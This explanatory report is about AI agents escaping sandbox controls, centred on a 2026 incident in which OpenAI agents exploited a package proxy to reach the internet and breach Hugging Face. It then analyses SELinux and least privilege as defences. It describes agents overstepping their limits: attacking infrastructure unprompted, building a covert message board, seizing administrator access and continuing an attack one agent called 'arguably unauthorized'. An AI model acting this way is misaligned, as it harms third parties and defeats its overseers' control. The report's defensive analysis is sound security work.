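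In May 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while no other model succeeded on more than 15. The testers had switched off the models' deployed safety filters. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent took any action, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit.

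These scores also come from targets with standard protections, such as memory address randomisation, disabled. Turning the protections on stopped most of the attacks. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks that way, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

In other ways the headline scores are too low. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours. Each model's score reflects a single attempt per task, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. Across all models and runs, agents solved 239 of the 898 tasks at least once.

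### Finding a flaw that nobody has reported

An attacker facing a fully updated package proxy has no description of a flaw to start from. Willison points out that ExploitGym is designed to test the use of known flaws, not their discovery, but the models sometimes used flaws they had not been given. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value 226 times, 69 of them through a different flaw from the one provided. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw in 90 of its 210 successes. Most often, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the original while studying the code. Some of these may not have been real discoveries, since the models could have known about published flaws in older software.

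*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the AI security evaluation company Irregular, tests discovery more directly. Its challenges use real software and hardware and require finding previously unknown flaws. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". The difficulty labels seem rather rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, but that difference of three percentage points is much smaller than the improvement between the two models.

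### Moving through a defended network

Once an attacker controls an endpoint with a route into a company's network, only the network's internal defences remain. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a result on roughly this situation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in.

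The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model began on a machine with access to the network but had no account on the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research section without hints.

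Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. In April, the best result on AISI's company-network simulations was still Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

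If the network's protections had been strong and independent, 23 successes in 23 completed runs would have been almost impossible. The result is some evidence against multiplying the protections' failure rates when the attacker is this capable. But all the runs attacked the same network, so a weakness that one run could find was there for the others too, and the 23 successes are not separate pieces of evidence.

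Several test conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. Fifteen hours is a long time for an attack to go unnoticed in a company with a competent security team. One important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they may have skipped one of the layers. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

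AISI had given a similar warning about its April simulations, where models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. In a real network, an attacker who has to avoid detection may be slower or fail. But an attacker who can try again for $168 does not need a high success rate.

### Why the tests do not supply a value for p

None of these scores can be used directly in the formula. ExploitGym's tasks begin with a known flaw, so its results don't measure how often a package proxy or model library has a flaw. Its targets are mostly programs with memory errors, while the flaws in OpenAI's package server involved forged requests and credential handling. AISI's models started inside the network. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of such tests, likewise concludes that they give a working definition of cyber capability but do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous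 attacks.

The tests also don't show whether an agent would attack without being told to, because their designers instructed the models to break in. Most working agents are given more ordinary tasks, and an agent that never looks for a flaw in its package proxy poses little danger to it, however capable the agent is. But an agent with an ordinary task may still attempt an attack. OpenAI describes one that attempted request forgery in May because it could not open some files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet.

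The scores are better evidence about the direction of change. If a newer model finds several times as many flaws in the same software as its predecessor, the second component of p has risen for any endpoint the model might attack. An operator who judged an allowlist acceptable in early 2026 has reason to reassess it, even if no entry has changed.

### How much faster repair helps

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws first. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reported the remarks in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Each repair lowers p for operators who install it but may raise p for those who don't,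 because attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw.

Horne nevertheless expected more attacks. His colleague Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had argued in September that defenders might fall behind because they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Hugging Face had met one such limit in July, when the safety filters of commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the commands used against it, so it switched to a model that it ran itself.

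In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it said none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is fairly encouraging for operators, because installing updates promptly and taking ordinary care would keep an endpoint out of reach of most current attackers. These measures would give less protection against an agent that can find flaws on its own, as OpenAI's did.

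Updates also can't fix weaknesses that aren't software flaws. Martin writes that in most of the summer 2026 cases where AI models reached real systems during security tests, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If p is to cover every way an endpoint can fail, it has to include the chance that someone has left a working credential where an agent can find it.

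## What happened when OpenAI's permitted package server failed?

From May to July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly reached the internet through a package proxy, one of the few services their sandboxes could contact. In July, some of them went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the fullest account in a technical report on August 26.

### The intended arrangement

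During training and testing, OpenAI ran each agent's code in its own container. The container had ordinary tools, such as a command line, Python and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, and others could use a limited part of the internet.

Packages came from JFrog Artifactory, a commercial package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own machines. It had internet access even when the sandboxes did not, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credentials. Some workloads could also use WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central rules.

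OpenAI wanted these controls to stop unauthorised traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations, and show which model had done what on the network. The shared login worked against the last aim because it didn't identify which sandbox had sent a request. Otherwise the design was fairly conventional.

### Misuse in May and June

The trouble began during ordinary tasks, not hacking tests. The agent that tried request forgery on May 8 did so because it could not open the files for a spreadsheet. It failed to get online but left a file on Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a protein database file it lacked. Other agents started finding such notes the next day and added their own.

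By May 26, agents had found a request-forgery flaw they could exploit, partly by using information from this message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access only to download packages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), on May 7 OpenAI had begun testing the research model that later drove most of the intrusion. Getting online therefore took less than three weeks.

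On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload got a similar result from WebCache, and OpenAI mentions no software flaw in that service. The agents found Hugging Face login tokens that people had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to send write requests through WebCache, and set up a relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion. The incident is still a good example of a permitted service extending a sandbox's reach through its normal function, since WebCache passed on the requests and Hugging Face ran the program as it would for any account holder. A proxy that accepts only read requests, like METR's, would probably have refused the write requests.

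A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test used a faulty signature check on Artifactory to turn the shared login into administrator access. This let them install plugins, and by June 29 they were using plugins to run their own commands on the server.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was probably the best chance to prevent what followed, because responders had identified the server and evaluation involved two weeks before agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

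### The shutdown and rebuild

Heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down late on July 4. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user, plugins that could run commands, and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and another in June.

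A rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the route to administrator access. Agents tried three times that day to reach outside addresses through the new server and failed each time. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again by making the new server send requests for them, much as they had in May. The repair addressed the administrator takeover that responders had been investigating, but Artifactory could still connect to the internet, and agents found another way to use that connection. Removing the shared login did not stop them because parts of the server accepted requests without a login.

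The rebuild also erased the message board, and agents soon made a new one. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been in training while the old board and the earlier internet access existed. Wiping the server would not undo any behaviour that training had already reinforced.

### From the proxy to Hugging Face

On July 9, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through the proxy.

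Agents targeted Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold solutions to their test. Between July 11 and 13, they used credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

The route also passed through a machine that neither company owned. Fortune (2026) reports that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left an application open to the public, and that an agent used it as a base for the attack without breaching Modal's own platform. Agents later used a stolen key to connect this application to Hugging Face's private network. The sandbox's transitive reach had grown from one package server to the internet, and then to Hugging Face's private network.

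Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and said it had notified law enforcement, according to The Record. OpenAI still did not know its agents were responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert exposed the agents on July 19, eleven days after they had regained internet access. It flagged unusual use of identities associated with Artifactory. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

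### Why a better firewall would not have helped

The blocked connection on July 9 is the clearest evidence in the case that the firewall worked. By then the agent controlled the machine around its sandbox and might have been able to disable a rule stored there, but the outbound controls still stopped the connection. A stricter filter on direct connections would have had the same result, and the agent would still have had access to Artifactory.

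OpenAI's first account of the escape gave the proxy a smaller role. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models exploited the proxy and then moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. In that case, poor separation between internal machines would deserve much of the blame. The August report instead identifies flaws in Artifactory as the agents' main route to the internet. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), also describes the proxy as one of the sandbox's main permitted routes out. The August report is more credible because it followed another month of investigation and gives the times of individual requests to the minute.

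OpenAI concluded that denying the workloads direct internet access "proved insufficient" when they could exploit shared services to reach the internet indirectly. It removed Artifactory from the environment and redesigned the network.

### Internet access did not require code execution

Agents exploited several weaknesses in Artifactory, and the order matters when judging the claim that one remote-code-execution flaw defeats the perimeter.

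| Date | Weakness | What agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Shared login that allowed uploads | A message board |
| May 26 | Request forgery | Internet access |
| June 26 | Faulty signature check | Administrator access to the server |
| June 29 | Plugins open to administrators | Commands on the server |
| July 8 | Request forgery | Internet access again, after the rebuild |
| July 13 | Unsafe handling of package data | Commands on the rebuilt server, and its signing key |

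Only the July 13 flaw was remote code execution in the strict sense. In June, agents ran commands by becoming administrators and using a feature intended for administrators. By July 13, they had been online for five days and running code at Hugging Face for two. The escape therefore gives little support to the literal claim about a single remote-code-execution flaw, because the perimeter had already failed through a lesser flaw. The case is much better evidence for the broader argument that permission to contact a service amounts to trusting it.

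Code execution did matter inside OpenAI. On July 13, the agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens, which let them create administrator credentials at will. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key material in server storage that anyone could read, and made themselves administrators again. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over the machine running Artifactory, then gained administrator control of a research cluster. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud credential store and created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

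Most of that damage came after the alert, which arrived at about noon UTC. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. That is not slow for a team working out what an unfamiliar alert means, but in less than five hours after first stealing cloud credentials, the agents had gained administrator control of the cluster and deleted some of what they had created there.

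### How severity ratings can mislead

A security team that relied on published severity ratings could have patched these flaws in the wrong order. JFrog published advisories for 13 Artifactory flaws on July 27. It rated the unsafe handling of package data and the faulty signature check as high severity, but rated all four flaws involving unintended server requests as medium. *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives one of those four a score of 6.5 out of 10.

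For an ordinary company, these ratings are sensible. An employee who can make the package server fetch a web page gains little if their own computer is already online, although the server might also be able to open internal pages. A sandboxed agent that exploits the same flaw gains access to the whole internet. The rating describes the flaw in a typical installation and can't account for an operator who uses the server as part of a security boundary.

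### The configuration that the flaws required

According to JFrog's advisories, an attacker needed only a login with few privileges to exploit several of the July flaws. One of the July flaws involving server requests required permission to read a particular type of package repository. According to INCIBE's record, an attacker could exploit the flaw it covers without logging in if the operator had enabled anonymous access to the repository.

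These conditions would stop many strangers on the internet, but they were little obstacle to OpenAI's agents, which first had the shared login and then used anonymous access after OpenAI withdrew that login. Every agent that had received the shared login counted as an "authenticated user", a phrase that is normally reassuring in an advisory because it suggests an employee whom the company can identify and dismiss.

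Turning off anonymous access would have made the attack harder, but it would not have made Artifactory safe to expose to hostile clients. On August 28 JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that, in the default configuration, could let anyone able to reach the server gain administrator access without logging in. The flaw affected versions that already had the July fixes. JFrog has since made the software safer by default. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, from September 5 administrators can no longer install plugins over the network unless someone enables the feature.

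JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the time taken to repair a flaw is now the leading factor in security. It praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't specify which event that was. Agents had been using request forgery since May 26, and OpenAI first reported an Artifactory flaw to JFrog on July 6, 41 days later. JFrog published its advisories three weeks after that. Faster repair would have shortened the last part of this period, but a vendor can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported, and the agents kept finding new flaws.

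JFrog makes a better point about the message board. It attributes the board to an upload credential left where agents could use it, and advises operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

### An AI event or an ordinary isolation failure?

People disagreed about whether the incident mainly revealed something new about AI or an ordinary failure to isolate a dangerous workload.

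Ordinary security mistakes plausibly explain much of the incident. OpenAI had connected its sandboxes to a server with broad internet access, given many of them the same login, and allowed an evaluation to continue after an alert had correctly identified the problem. A skilled human intruder could have used the same openings. Willison reports that the Hugging Face team likewise thought a human attacker could have found and used the flaws in its own systems, and that the main difference was speed. Rapid7 and GitLab also drew mostly conventional lessons about package servers and their network access.

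The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an apology second. That may be fair, but it has no bearing on how the agents got out.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system had designed and carried out. OpenAI eventually concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as of security.

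OpenAI's investigation gives some support to this view. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents looked for a way out mainly when they were stuck. OpenAI also found that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face even though they already had the answer they needed, because they had read online that the test's graders would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so days of intrusion did not improve their scores. At least one agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be out of scope, but still leaned towards pursuing its goal.

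The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions and the software around them. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, and found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than a hundred times rarer. That difference could not be due to any firewall rule. However, a company that runs millions of agents would still have to expect some attacks.

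Poor isolation explains how the agents could leave, and the models' behaviour explains why they tried. A person who could not open the files needed for a spreadsheet would normally tell whoever set the task rather than attack the package server.

If Artifactory had been able to contact only the registries it needed, the agents could not have used it to reach the open internet, though they might still have reached Hugging Face if that was one of its sources. They could also still have built the message board and taken over the server. If the models had been unwilling to attack anything outside their task, neither company would have suffered this intrusion, but a malicious package or someone who planted instructions in a web page could still have exploited the flaws.

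The isolation failure is the more useful explanation for an operator setting network policy, who can usually change what a proxy may contact but can't retrain the model. The AI explanation is more useful for judging how urgent that change is. An internal package server used to be fairly safe from its own clients because almost none of them would spend weeks looking for flaws in it. OpenAI's agents did, although nobody had told them to attack it.

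### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The cause was much simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment had left the connection open. When Claude's search led to real systems, Claude treated them as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that, unlike in the OpenAI case, Claude did not have to exploit an unknown flaw to get online.

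Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026). This rate is unreliable because Anthropic's search of the records, which used an AI agent, left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in those runs.

Anthropic's cases are therefore evidence in favour of outbound firewalls. There was no working boundary for a permitted service to undermine, and a correctly configured allowlist would probably have blocked the connections. The cases are weaker evidence than the OpenAI incident about whether models will try to defeat a boundary. OpenAI's agent looked for another way out after it was blocked on July 9, whereas Claude was never blocked and had been given a false description of its surroundings.

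Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a third case, in which a firewall would not have helped. On August 4 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it access. The mistake in Anthropic's own evaluations was easier to catch, because someone could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before the first run and seen it load.

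## What do least privilege and SELinux add?

On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, so the agent went through the package server instead. A firewall around a sandbox cannot limit what an attacker does on a server that the sandbox may contact. Access controls on the server's own machine can impose that limit, because they determine which files, programs and connections the server software may use, even after an attacker takes it over. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) built into the Linux operating system, is a leading example. The ideas behind it date from the 1970s.

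### Least privilege and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Limiting privileges mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. They added that the principle shows designers where to install "firewalls", meaning barriers inside a computer, since network firewalls came later.

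An allowlist applies least privilege to the sandbox, but the services on the list need limits too, as OpenAI's package server did.

The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. It depends on a reliable way to identify who made each request, which OpenAI's shared login did not provide. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

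Another of the eight principles is to minimise the machinery that users share, since anything they share may let information pass between them. The agents' message board on OpenAI's package server is an example. A package proxy always breaks this principle to some extent, because it exists to store one set of packages for many clients. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

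### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on protecting computers that many people used at once. Anderson's panel thought that defences against outsiders were mostly adequate, and that the unsolved problem was a malicious user who already had access to the computer and could write programs for it. An AI agent that misbehaves in its sandbox is in much the same position, and so is anyone who has planted instructions for it.

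Anderson's answer was a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user behind it has permission, and whether that permission covers the action, such as reading or writing. The mechanism that does this has to meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test.

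GitHub's agent firewall comes fairly close to meeting the first two conditions for connections out of the sandbox. The agent cannot change the rules, and all its traffic has to pass through the firewall. But when a package server opens its own files or makes its own connections, those actions don't pass through the sandbox's firewall. A reference monitor for them has to be on the server's machine, usually in the kernel, because programs already have to go through the kernel to open files and connections.

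The third condition is the hardest to meet. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of the time, which had 100,000 instructions or more. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code.

### Discretionary and mandatory access control

Under ordinary Linux permissions, each file's owner decides which other accounts may read, change or run it. This is called discretionary access control. Loscocco and Smalley (2001), in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, object that it considers only the user's identity and the file's ownership. Every program inherits all the permissions of the user who runs it, so a downloaded game can read the user's tax records and make them readable to everyone. Many system services also run with far more privilege than they need, and a flaw in any one of them can give an attacker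 control of the whole machine.

Under mandatory access control (MAC), a security administrator sets the rules, and ordinary users and their programs cannot change them. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998), in *The Inevitability of Failure*, argue that no computer can be secure without it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many security tools, such as encryption software and the proxies in a firewall, are ordinary programs.
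2. These tools work only if an attacker cannot tamper with them, bypass them or impersonate them.
3. Only the operating system can ensure this, and discretionary permissions are too weak, because a malicious program can change whatever its user can change.
4. Therefore, security tools need an operating system with mandatory controls.

The paper applies this to firewalls. The exposed machines in a firewall run proxy software that may have flaws. Mandatory controls on those machines can confine each proxy so that "penetrations are narrowly limited". Two firewall products, Sidewinder and the DTE firewall, already used such controls in 1998. Loscocco and colleagues also pointed out that when a firewall lets someone use a service on another machine, that machine's own operating system has to prevent misuse of the service. Their point, made 28 years before the Hugging Face intrusion, is very close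 to the argument about permitted endpoints.

Premise 3 is too strong. An operator can protect a security tool by putting it where the attacker's code can't reach it, as Vercel does by running its firewall outside the sandbox. The paper concedes that nobody can bypass an encryption device wired between the sender and the receiver, though it considers this less flexible. But the premise holds for a typical package server, where the code that checks logins and the code that handles clients' requests run on one machine under one account.

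### How SELinux decides

SELinux gives every process and every file a label. The most important part of the label is its type, and the type of a process is also known as its domain. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel decides in three steps:

1. It checks the ordinary permissions. If they forbid the access, the decision ends there, as Red Hat's *Introduction* to SELinux explains. SELinux can therefore take access away but never add any.
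2. It looks up the type of the process, the type of the file, and the action that the program wants to perform.
3. It searches the policy for a rule that allows that action between those types. If there is no such rule, it refuses.

The same steps apply to other kinds of object, including network connections. *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux*, a companion paper by Loscocco and Smalley, reports about 140 separate permissions in the original version, across 28 classes of object. The policy has to grant each one explicitly.

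Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended this kind of default denial because its mistakes are easier to notice. When someone forgets to allow a legitimate action, a program stops working and a user complains, whereas forgetting to forbid a harmful one may leave no sign. Linux developers saw an example in 2005, when they added a new SELinux permission for outbound connections. Airlie (2005) replied on the kernel mailing list that a standard Fedora machine could no longer make any outgoing TCP connections, and guessed that the change was responsible. An older policy would have had no rule for the new permission.

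The policy also controls how a process gets its domain. Loscocco and Smalley give the example of disk-repair tools, which have to read and write the raw disk, bypassing the permissions on individual files. The policy gives that power to only one domain. A process can enter the domain only by running a program file with the right label, and only start-up scripts and authorised administrators may do so. An attacker who becomes root in another domain still can't write to the raw disk, a restriction that ordinary permissions can't impose.

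SELinux saves its recent access decisions to avoid repeating work, a practice that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The kernel clears the saved decisions when an administrator loads a new policy, and it checks permission again each time a program reads from or writes to a file. In the 2001 version, however, a program that had already mapped a file into its memory could keep using the mapped parts after a new policy withdrew access.

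### A package proxy before and after confinement

Suppose a company runs a package proxy on a Linux machine under a dedicated account without root privileges. An attacker in a sandbox exploits a remote-code-execution flaw in the proxy and can now run code as that account.

With ordinary permissions alone, the attacker can do whatever the proxy's account can do. The account owns the stored packages and the file that holds the proxy's registry key. It can read any file open to all accounts, which on many Linux machines includes other services' settings and sometimes unprotected secrets. It can start most installed programs, including command shells and tools for exploring a network. If the account owns the proxy's program files, the attacker can alter them to keep control after a restart. Unless another firewall blocks it, the proxy can connect to any host on any port.

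Now suppose that the administrator had put the proxy in a domain of its own, called pkgproxy_t. The core of a simplified policy might be three rules:

```
allow pkgproxy_t pkgproxy_conf_t:file { open read getattr };
allow pkgproxy_t pkgproxy_cache_t:file { create open read write getattr };
allow pkgproxy_t http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
```

The first rule lets the proxy read its settings, including the registry key, but not change them. (The permission "getattr" covers details such as a file's size.) The second lets it store packages and read them back. The third lets it open connections to the ports used for web traffic. A working policy would need many more rules, for instance to let the proxy start, load shared libraries, write logs, look up hostnames and accept clients. As long as none of these rules is too generous, the attacker's position after the takeover is much worse:

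| What the attacker can use | Ordinary account | Same account, confined by SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The proxy's own files, and any file open to all accounts | Settings, registry key, stored packages, logs and libraries |
| Programs | Most programs on the machine | The proxy itself |
| Outbound connections | Any host, any port | Any host, but only on web ports, plus name lookups |
| Control over permissions | Can change them on the proxy's own files | Cannot change the SELinux policy |

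In a similar case from Red Hat's *Examples*, an attacker takes over a Samba file server, but SELinux normally prevents them from using it to read or write the files of a MariaDB database on the same machine.

The attacker still has serious access. Without a command shell, the attacker can't use the machine's other tools, but code already running inside the proxy doesn't need a shell to read files or open connections. The attacker can read the proxy's registry key and write to the package store, because the proxy needs permission to do both.

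An administrator could reduce the danger from altered packages by splitting the proxy into two programs, one that downloads packages and one that serves them to clients. Each would have its own SELinux domain, and only the downloader could write to the store. An attacker who took over the serving program could still send altered packages to clients directly, but could not leave them in the store for other programs to deliver later.

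In the earlier formula for the risk from an allowlist, SELinux has little effect on p, the chance that an endpoint has a flaw the attacker can exploit. It lowers q, the chance that exploiting the flaw gives the attacker something beyond that endpoint. For this proxy, q remains high because the third rule allows web connections to any host.

### Port labels do not identify hosts

SELinux labels network ports as well as files. Linux Journal's *Networking in NSA Security-Enhanced Linux* shows how a policy labels the standard printer port by naming its protocol and number, 515. The check on outbound connections, which Smalley (2005) submitted in *Add name_connect permission check*, looks up the label by protocol and port number and ignores the destination's address. The check therefore gives the same result for a package registry and the attacker's own server if both use port 443.

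O'Reilly's *Linux netfilter and SECMARK support* concludes that port labels can't control where an application connects. SELinux used to offer labels for addresses and network interfaces too, but these had flaws and have largely fallen out of use. In December 2014, the developer Paul Moore wrote on Red Hat Bugzilla that he had experimental code for adding an address to a port label. According to another Bugzilla entry, the feature still needed a working version in the kernel in February 2018. Port labels are therefore much weaker at restricting destinations than an ordinary allowlist, which can distinguish one host from another.

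**Packet labelling.** A feature called SECMARK fills much of this gap by combining SELinux with the firewall on the same machine. The firewall's rules give each packet a label according to its address, port or other network details. SELinux rules then state which domains may send or receive packets with that label. For the package proxy, the administrator could label all traffic to and from the approved registries' addresses and add one rule:

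```
allow pkgproxy_t registry_packet_t:packet { send recv };
```

If no rule lets the proxy exchange other packets with outside hosts, an attacker who controls it can contact only those registry addresses. A plain firewall on the same machine could impose the same limit, but the limit would normally apply to every program there. With packet labels, the administrator can let an update tool reach one set of hosts and the proxy another. *Secure Networking with SELinux* (2007) gives the example of two copies of the Apache web server on one machine. One has access to confidential data and accepts only internal connections, and the other serves public pages to the internet.

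*Using SELinux and iptables Together* describes a working version for a Fedora laptop. The writer had put off using SECMARK for years, fearing an "explosion of types". For instance, labelling traffic separately for ten services on four networks would take 40 packet types, and each could need rules for many programs. The writer settled on three types: internal traffic, name lookups sent to outside servers, and all other external traffic. With a few exceptions, programs that started with the machine could use only the internal network, while programs that the user started could use both internal and external networks.

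The same article warns that taking the firewall down could give programs more access. Without the firewall, the kernel treats every packet as unlabelled, and the standard policy at the time let all networked programs send and receive unlabelled packets. Fedora later moved those permissions into a separate module that administrators can disable. With that module disabled, losing the firewall would cut confined programs off. Packet labels also share the general weaknesses of address rules.

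SECMARK labels never leave the machine. Moore's *Introduction to Labeled Networking on Linux* (2008) describes a separate system of peer labels, which carry the sender's security label to the receiving machine. An internal package server could use them to tell which kind of workload sent a request, even if all the workloads shared a login. But peer labels require an additional protocol to manage them, according to Packt's *Understanding labeled networking*. An operator might install that protocol on its own machines, but can't expect a public registry to support it.

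### What each policy leaves to trust

With SELinux, as with a firewall, the operator still has to trust whatever the policy permits. If SELinux permits a proxy to write to the package store, the operator has to trust the proxy to write genuine packages. Loscocco and colleagues accepted that some programs would always need special privileges, and recommended type enforcement partly to keep those privileges to a minimum.

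The sandbox's firewall and SELinux differ most after remote code execution in the proxy. Unlike the firewall, SELinux still restricts the proxy, because the kernel enforces SELinux's rules based on the process's label, which stays the same no matter whose code the process is running.

SELinux does much less against request forgery. A package proxy has to open web connections to work. If an attacker tricks it into fetching a forbidden page, the kernel allows the request because an approved domain is making an approved kind of connection. The kernel has no information about who chose the address, so this is the confused-deputy problem again. SELinux can block a forged request to a port the proxy never needs, such as a database's, but many internal services use the ordinary web ports. Packet labels could stop forged requests to unapproved addresses, but they would then effectively be a second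 firewall around the proxy.

In the OpenAI incident, port labels would not have stopped the request forgery that got agents online, because the package server was allowed web access to download packages. SELinux could have been more useful once agents were running their own commands on the server. A strict policy could have stopped the server from starting other programs or reading files it didn't need, which might have slowed the agents' spread inside OpenAI.

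A firewall also has the advantage that it can protect an operator from software the operator doesn't control. An administrator can't install an SELinux policy on GitHub's servers or a public registry, but can decide whether a sandbox may contact them. SELinux is therefore mainly an option for internal services such as package proxies.

### Dependence on the kernel

The kernel enforces SELinux, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel can switch the enforcement off. A contributor who posts as travis (2010) recalled on Dailydave, a security mailing list, that critics thought this made mandatory access control (MAC) worthless. They also argued that adding more code to the kernel is the wrong way to make it secure. In response, travis, who defended SELinux but no longer used it, argued that any protection fails against an attacker with more privilege than the protection has, and that if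 this made MAC worthless, the kernel would have no reason to check privileges at all.

The reply is right that a control can be worth having even if some attackers can defeat it, because they then need a flaw in the kernel as well as one in the service. SELinux can also make kernel flaws harder to reach. According to Red Hat's *SELinux examples*, an SELinux setting that stops programs from tracing other programs blocked a route to root privileges through a kernel flaw published in 2019. A policy can do this only if it happens to forbid use of the function that contains the flaw.

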